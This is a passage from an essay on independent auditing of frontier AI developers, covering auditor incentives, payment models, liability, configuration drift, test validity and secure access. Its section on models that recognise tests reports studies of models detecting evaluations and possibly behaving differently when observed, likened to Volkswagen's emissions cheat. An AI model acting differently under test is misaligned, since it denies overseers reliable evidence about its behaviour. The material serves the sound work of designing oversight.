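Many audits under the old system were false. Auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for particles in their smoke, but the rechecks found that only 41 per cent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the rechecks. The auditors seem to have picked numbers that would pass without attracting attention. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit.

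The new rules cut these false reports by about 80 per cent, to roughly 5 per cent of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from attracting better firms.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than those under the old system, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of this difference, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers limit the influence of the highest readings. The reductions were mostly in water pollution and at the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This fits how the regulator treated violations, since it often threatened to close plants that exceeded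 a limit more than tenfold, or cut off their electricity, but seldom did so to plants just over it.

### What the experiment can show about AI

Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, so they cannot tell how much each change helped. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests the bonuses mattered, but the researchers did not randomize the bonuses separately.

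They argue that each part works only if the others are in place. If a central pool pays the auditor but the plant still chooses who it is, the plant can look for a lenient one. An assigned auditor can still take a bribe if nobody rechecks the readings. In the earlier example, a 20 per cent chance of discovery gives lying an expected cost of 80, less than the 100 from renewing the contract. Rechecks at that rate would make honesty more profitable only if assignment had also taken the renewal decision away from the client.

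The experiment shows that better incentives can change what the same auditor reports, but not how large the change would be in AI or whether it would last longer than two years. An AI audit may also be harder to check than a pollution reading, which a second laboratory can repeat at the same pipe, because two honest AI auditors may disagree about how to test a model.

Reputation may also do more to keep auditors accurate in AI than it did in Gujarat. Large accounting firms have more to lose than small pollution auditors, and Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors can have stronger incentives to be accurate in a market with a few large firms. They add that recent American history shows this is not enough without public oversight. Even in Gujarat, they found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more.

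Honest audits might change AI developers' behaviour less than they changed the behaviour of the Gujarat plants. The regulator there could shut a factory, whereas the largest penalty for a first violation in Illinois is $1 million.

### Which factory auditors record more violations

The audited company hires the auditor directly in every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of. Factory inspections are a partial exception, because some brands pay for audits of their suppliers while others leave the supplier to pay. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) used this difference to study 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries. The auditors checked for problems such as child labour, excessive working hours and blocked fire exits, and recorded an average of 6.5 violations per audit. The study compared audits of the same factory, so lasting differences between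 factories could not explain the results.

| Feature of the audit | Violations recorded |
|---|---|
| The factory or its agent paid, instead of the buyer | 8% fewer |
| The team included someone who had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The best-trained auditor had taken one more training course | 2% more |
| All-female team, compared with an all-male team | 6% more |
| Mixed team, compared with an all-male team | 7% more |

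The effect of payment looks modest, at about half a violation per audit. But a single company carried out all these audits, and the buyers normally decided who would pay, so factories had little chance to shop for a lenient auditor. Payment might matter more where factories can do that. The evidence is also weaker than Gujarat's because payers were not randomly assigned and nobody repeated the audits, so a longer list of violations was not necessarily more accurate.

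*Monitoring the Monitors* (2014), an earlier summary of the research from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, treats the result for returning auditors as support for rotation. Rotation would be expensive in AI because each new team has to learn how the developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year in such cases. An audit firm could also keep the client but replace some of the team each year, which would add new perspectives while the firm kept some of what it had learned.

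### Few clients, controlled access and free credits

Auditors of frontier AI have few possible clients. Brundage and colleagues note that other professions often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's annual fees. An auditor whose clients all paid the same fees would need at least seven of them to stay below 15 per cent and eleven to stay below 10. There may not be that many frontier developers willing to hire the same firm, so Brundage and colleagues think AI may need a higher limit. Audit firms could also take on other kinds of client.

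Honest reporting costs an auditor more when the client is large. If the renewal in the example were worth 300, honesty would be more profitable than concealment only if the chance of discovery exceeded 75 per cent. If the renewal were worth more than 400, concealment would be more profitable even if discovery were certain.

The need for access can put the same pressure on auditors who charge no fee. METR's only payment from OpenAI for its 2026 inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face was about $400,000 in free credits for running OpenAI's models.

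There is a good case that the credits did not bias the findings. They paid for analysing the evidence, and METR disclosed them. Without them, METR would have had to spend donors' money or examine fewer records, and a less thorough inquiry would not obviously have been more independent. Using a competitor's model would have meant sending OpenAI's confidential records to that competitor. METR's findings were also unflattering to OpenAI. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) called the details in METR's and OpenAI's reports strange and unsettling, and ranked the episode among the most consequential shocks in the history of AI.

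However, an auditor can be frank about the questions a developer allows and still leave out more damaging ones. In this case, METR's report left out whether OpenAI's safeguards had been adequate. METR also says it made corrections and changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. It stands by its conclusions, but says its work depends on strong relationships with companies. Its need for future access therefore seems a more serious source of pressure than the credits.

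Developers could fix the problem with credits fairly easily by paying into a fund open to any qualified investigator. Access is harder to fix. Illinois auditors will have a legal right to the materials they need, but only after the developer has chosen them as its auditors.

### Changing who pays and who chooses

Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to having the audited company pay. Insurers could pay for audits, as could businesses that use AI in high-stakes work. A regulator could run a pooled fund, or the industry could fund audits through a levy. A 0.2 per cent levy on revenue would raise $1 million from a developer with $500 million in revenue, the lowest revenue covered in Illinois. That is about the minimum estimated cost of an audit at AAL-2, the second of the four assurance levels.

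Brundage and colleagues think the option of having insurers or regulators pay auditors deserves particular attention, but they do not recommend any one payment model because there is so little evidence. A regulator's pooled fund could also pay for audits of the catastrophic harms that insurers exclude from their policies.

The Gujarat experiment suggests that a pool should be combined with assigned auditors. A regulator could choose at random from a list of auditors who have the right skills and no conflict of interest. Because few specialists are available, the list might sometimes contain only one name, and the choice would not be random. But the developer would still lose the power to dismiss an auditor for a harsh report. The FTC's later order against Facebook achieved part of this.

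Cooling-off rules address another reward, the prospect of a job with the client, typically by making people wait before moving between an auditor and a company it audits. In AI, a long wait could exclude many of the few people who understand frontier models. Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees of a developer could do narrow technical tasks on an audit but not lead it. Lead auditors should own no shares in the company, and other team members should disclose any they own.

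Disclosing how much an auditor earns from the company it audits is the cheapest remedy and probably the weakest. Readers who know that an auditor gets half its income from one developer can treat its report on that developer with caution, but they cannot tell how much the auditor left out. Disclosure is more useful to an insurer or government department that can refuse to accept the report.

### Making false reports riskier

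Liability and accreditation both give an auditor more to lose. If courts could make the auditor in the example pay 1,000 for a false report instead of 400, the chance of discovery would need to exceed only 10 per cent for an honest report to be more profitable than a false one.

Too much liability could drive auditors away. If an auditor earns $1 million from an audit and faces a 1 per cent chance of a $200 million claim, the expected cost of the claim is $2 million, so even an honest auditor should refuse the work. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors might refuse to examine the most dangerous systems for this reason. They propose limited legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow best practice, but they also want to avoid a gap in which neither the developer nor the auditor is responsible for harm within the scope of the audit.

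How well accreditation works depends heavily on enforcement. The Gujarat auditors had government certificates, and each team had to include people with relevant degrees. They still filed false reports under a regulator that did little to check their work.

A public body that inspects auditors would make it more likely that unreported findings are discovered. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" that could ask a second auditor to repeat an audit with the same access, and could fine auditors for serious violations. To make it harder for any government or industry to control the body, they would give it several sources of funding, let more than one government appoint and remove board members, and reserve a significant share of board seats for people from outside the AI and audit industries.

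If this body rechecked half of all audits and caught every false report among them, lying in the example would have an expected cost of 200, twice the value of the renewal. Repeating whole audits would occupy scarce experts, so the body might recheck only the most important findings. Rechecking would probably be the best first addition to a law like Illinois's, because it would provide something close to the Gujarat rechecks without first settling who should pay. If the rechecks find many false reports, the law should then require assigned auditors.

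### Turning AI auditing into a profession

Professional training and ethics might also help auditors resist pressure from clients. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a joint study by the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, is based on interviews with 15 people who had experience of AI assurance, technical standards or training. The interviewees agreed that an AI assurance professional needs technical knowledge, an understanding of the law and experience of managing risk, but disagreed about how much of each is necessary and who should certify it.

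Groves and colleagues conclude that certifying auditors is not a "silver bullet". They recommend separate certification tracks for different specialisms, because someone who checks lending software needs different knowledge from someone who checks a social media service. The factory study supports this emphasis on specific skills. Teams with training in auditing recorded more violations, while having a team member with a graduate degree made no detectable difference.

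*Going pro?* also calls for strong professional norms and an ethical culture. Those norms could help an auditor refuse to change a finding, especially if the profession would discipline anyone who agreed to change it. But Groves and colleagues also want training and standards to show how assurance supports clients' business priorities. That may persuade more companies to buy audits when no law requires them, but it could also encourage auditors to see themselves as consultants to the company. The profession would therefore need clear rules about whose interests come first.

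Even an honest, well-trained auditor can be assigned to check the wrong things. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (September 2026) warns that a badly designed system could miss the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. It cites New York City's law on hiring tools as an example of too narrow a scope. To be effective, assessment therefore has to be independent, cover the right harms, and serve the people exposed to them. Changing who pays the auditor will not make a developer's policy any safer if the auditor may check only whether the developer followed it.

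### What the first compulsory audits could reveal

The first Illinois audits could provide much better evidence about AI auditors than Gujarat can, if officials or researchers collect the right data. The most useful data would come from rechecks, in which a second auditor examines the same evidence without knowing the first one's conclusion. If ten developers were audited and a regulator repeated two of the audits, the regulator would have a 49 per cent chance of finding nothing wrong even if 30 per cent of all audits were false. Rechecking individual findings would be more informative, because a 20 per cent sample from ten audits with 50 findings each would contain 100 findings.

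Researchers should look for results that fall just inside a developer's limits. Suppose again that the limit is eight of the ten steps to a biological weapon. If auditors keep reporting seven and second auditors often find eight or nine when they recheck, the first auditors are probably protecting their clients. If the second auditors find fewer steps as often as they find more, an unreliable test is the more likely cause.

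Each auditor could disclose its fee, the share of its income from the developer, and any changes it made to its conclusions after the developer saw a draft. Researchers could then check whether developers replace auditors more often after harsh reports than after lenient ones. If they do, that would show that auditors face pressure to soften their findings, and the rechecks would show whether they give in to it.

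The case for assigned auditors and pooled fees will be strong if strict auditors lose clients and rechecks show that many favourable findings are false. If neither happens often, letting developers choose and pay their own auditors is probably good enough. A few states or countries could compare the two arrangements more clearly by assigning auditors to some developers at random while others go on choosing their own.

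## Whether AI can be audited as accounts and products are

Even an honest, well-paid auditor cannot help much if nobody knows how to examine the system. Sceptics argue that AI is harder to audit than accounts, boilers and toys for four reasons: AI systems change faster than auditors work, tests often measure the wrong thing, close inspection could let someone steal the model, and a model may behave differently during a test than in normal use.

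### Systems that change between audits

A developer can change an AI system without changing the underlying model itself. Suppose an auditor finds in March that a chatbot refuses to answer dangerous questions about pathogens. In April the developer loosens the filter that screens questions, lets the chatbot search the web and moves some customers to a cheaper model. The March finding was correct, but by May it no longer applies to the product people are using. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift.

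They propose that every finding list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and the way customers reach the system. If one of these changed materially, the finding would lapse or carry a warning until someone reviewed it. The looser filter would therefore suspend the March finding in April, before the next annual audit. The auditors would also check different parts of a company at different intervals.

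| Pace of change | Examples | When to check |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Management, safety culture, security | Once or twice a year |
| Occasional | Training runs, new releases, incidents | After each event |
| Constant | Filter settings, the system's responses to users | Continuously, with automatic alerts |

Older industries have simpler versions of these rules. American toymakers must retest a product after a material change, and an aviation company must apply to amend its certificate if it changes so that it no longer meets the requirements. An AI auditor can also review a finished year, as financial auditors do, to check, for example, whether a developer followed its release procedure. Such a review is less helpful to a hospital that wants to know whether the current version is safe.

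Auditors who started again after every update to an AI system would never finish, so they have to decide which changes matter, and this is difficult. Financial auditors have rules of thumb, such as treating a mistake of about 5 per cent of profit as large enough to count. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AI has no agreed equivalent. A minor change to a filter might do nothing or might let dangerous answers through.

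People can also do some of the continuous monitoring. American regulators already station inspectors at the largest banks and at nuclear plants. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a similar arrangement for frontier developers, so that outsiders could verify a slowdown in AI development. Krywko reports an objection in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, which is that auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff may find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, called the idea "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

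### Tests that measure the wrong thing

An inspector who raises the pressure in a boiler is testing almost exactly what matters, which is whether the boiler can withstand it. Asking a model questions about pathogens is a much less direct test of whether it could help someone build a biological weapon, because that person would also need materials and laboratory skill, which the questions do not cover.

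Even a good test covers very little of what people do with a model. If a model gives no dangerous answers in 3,000 randomly chosen conversations, a statistician can be 95 per cent confident that it gives them in fewer than about 1 in 1,000 conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, that could still mean up to about 100,000 dangerous answers. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, including the efforts of determined attackers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. The company expanded this warning six days after publication.

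Testing is better at showing that an AI system is dangerous than that it is safe, because one confirmed dangerous answer can disprove a developer's claim of safety, while thousands of harmless answers only make the claim more likely to be true.

Some measurement problems have simpler solutions. In Fortune (2026), Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained that the same system card barely explained OpenAI's own test of how often the model makes things up. The card did not give the number of questions, which matters because one extra correct answer raises the score by 2 percentage points on a 50-question test but only 0.02 points on a 5,000-question test. Developers can also rerun a test under different conditions until the score improves. An auditor can prevent this by fixing the questions, the scoring and the pass mark before anyone sees a result.

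Financial auditors also have to judge things they can't measure. A bank that has lent £1 billion must estimate how much its borrowers will fail to repay. If the bank estimates £30 million, its auditor checks the method and the data, compares earlier estimates with what borrowers later failed to repay, and may also calculate a range, such as £25 million to £40 million. The auditor can then accept £30 million as reasonable without promising that it is right.

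An AI auditor could treat a developer's estimate of risk in the same way, and METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports already come close to this. But the bank's auditor learns from past loans. Nobody has a record of AI-assisted biological attacks to compare with developers' forecasts, so developers could use a poor method for years before anyone noticed.

### Access without theft

Anyone who copied a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, could run it without the developer's safeguards. In February 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved outside researchers, and the full model then appeared on a public file-sharing network. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) cites this as an example of accidental exposure. The paper, written for the British security institute RUSI, drew on 39 experts and had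 support from Google, which has an interest in protecting its own models.

Hurel and colleagues found that every kind of access to an AI model carries some risk. The most dangerous is access that lets someone change the model, because an intruder could remove its safeguards or insert a hidden flaw. Asking the model questions is among the least dangerous, though someone who collects enough answers can train an imitation on them.

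Auditors can reduce the risk by asking only for the access their question requires. To check whether a developer ran a promised test, they need records and interviews but not the model's weights. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people, and that a million documents are no more useful to them than none. Interviews can reveal trade secrets, but they don't give auditors a copy of the model.

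For more sensitive work, Hurel and colleagues and Brundage and colleagues describe several protections:

- Auditors work on the developer's premises or on devices that the developer monitors.
- The computers let auditors test the model but not copy it.
- The developer logs each session, and the auditors' passwords expire automatically.
- Each auditor sees only part of the most sensitive material.
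- A secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer chip, runs the test so that the auditor cannot see the weights and the developer cannot see the questions.

Most of these are ordinary business precautions. When two competitors plan to merge, for example, "clean teams" study the confidential records and stay out of decisions where that information could give one side an unfair advantage. Secure enclaves are less ready. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried them with software from the non-profit OpenMined, but only on small systems that no customer was using.

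Secrecy is therefore a good reason to control outsiders' access but a weak reason to refuse it, especially since METR worked inside both OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two frontier developers, which is a reason for audits to cover security too. In May 2026, Hurel and colleagues knew of no shared international standard for outside access, so each developer could still decide which risks justified refusing it.

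### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a boiler, an AI model can sometimes detect that it is being inspected. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to suspect it was being tested in about 13 per cent of the transcripts from an automated assessment, especially when the scenario was strange. Anthropic still considered the model safe, but said its test scenarios urgently needed to be more realistic.

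Newer models seem to be better at telling tests from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models records of both and asked which were which. The models' scores were equivalent to picking out the test from a pair of records, one of each kind, between 76 and 89 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored higher than that company's older ones, although Anthropic's oldest was also its smallest.

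The measurement problem affects these results too. Questions that worked well for one model could do little better than chance for another, and scores also depended on which model had produced the records. Because Li and colleagues asked the models directly, their scores are closer to an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted. The models could also have answered dishonestly.

A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. The UK AI Security Institute examined Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in February 2026, and Anthropic published the results. The model mentioned being tested in 2.3 per cent of interactions, compared with about 11 per cent for two earlier models. Yet when shown a test beside a real conversation, it identified the test 80 per cent of the time, while the earlier models did so 62 and 72 per cent of the time. OpenAI also warns that what models write may not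 continue to show their reasoning about tests and oversight.

Recognising a test does not necessarily change what a model does. In an experiment that Krywko describes, models gave more cautious answers to people they took for employees of AI companies, but the effects were small on average. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were in a test, and another in which recognising a test and acting on that knowledge were separate abilities. A model that did act on it could behave better than it would in real use because someone was watching, or worse because it thought nothing in the test was real.

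This uncertainty can prevent a conclusion. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, also examined early versions of Claude Opus 4.6. It saw no flagrant misbehaviour, but the model's output referred to being tested so often that Apollo thought the results were weak evidence either way and declined to give a formal assessment. Financial auditors do the same when they cannot get enough evidence, and call it a disclaimer of opinion.

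Auditors of other products have also met this problem. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official emissions test and cut pollution during it. Researchers found the difference by measuring the exhaust on the road. Chiodo similarly wants auditors to sample what models do when they do not detect that they are being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the research group Transluce, replies that such samples do not help anyone anticipate new problems. Unlike Volkswagen's software, which engineers designed to deceive, a model could also learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it.

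Another approach is to change the model's internal calculations during the test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal calculations so that it acted as it did with real users. An auditor could do this only with access to the model's internals, so developers who restrict that access for security also make it harder for auditors to test models that recognize tests.

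### What AAL-3 and AAL-4 still need

At the two highest assurance levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, an auditor would have to show that a developer had not hidden anything important. Brundage and colleagues point out that an employee could carry a model out of a data centre on a USB stick, or switch off a safeguard in a moment. An auditor who examined only the systems the developer chose to present would miss both.

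Better records of computing use would help auditors rule out secret training. Suppose a developer's computers can do 100 units of work in a year and its records account for 97. The remaining 3 units would be too few to train a secret model that needed 10, but enough to train one that needed 2. Researchers would need reliable ways to prove what each computer had done, and independent teams would have to test those methods by trying to defeat them.

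Auditors would also need ways to check confidential information without seeing all of it. A mathematical technique called a zero-knowledge proof could let a developer show that it is still running the model the auditors examined, without revealing the model. These proofs still take too much computing power to use on frontier models. A data diode, a device that lets information travel in only one direction, could let a data centre send out reports of changes without giving outsiders a way in.

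In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if significant investment began soon, but they called both dates uncertain. The date for AAL-3 now looks optimistic, since METR's deepest published review of 2026 probably fell short of AAL-2.

### Auditing conduct and certifying safety

The four differences do much less damage to audits of what a company did than to certificates that a model is safe.

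| Claim | Can an auditor support it now? | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The developer followed its own policy | Yes, if the policy is specific | The developer may have hidden records, or the policy may be weak |
| Its internal controls worked last year | Yes, by testing a sample of them | The controls may have changed since |
| Its security practices meet a recognised standard | Yes, with help from experienced security testers | A skilled attacker may know a flaw that the testers missed |
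| The model lacked a certain ability in a certain test | Yes, for that version and those settings | Better testers might draw the ability out |
| The model is safe | No | Nobody has agreed how much risk is acceptable or has tests that could establish it |

The work in the first three rows resembles what accountants and security firms already do, and it covers most of what the Illinois audits will examine. Rapid change is manageable there because the auditor is examining past events. The auditor seldom needs the weights, and it matters little whether a model can recognize tests when the evidence is meeting records and interviews. This may become less true as AI systems do more of the developer's own work and write more of its records.

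The public has long expected more from financial audits than auditors promise, and readers could likewise assume too much about a developer that passes its Illinois audit.

The format of the report can make this less likely. Kim and colleagues rate a system's results as well as the process behind them. If the assessor cannot see enough to rate even one part, the whole system is rated "inadequate access". A developer with excellent paperwork therefore cannot earn a good overall grade while keeping its test results private.
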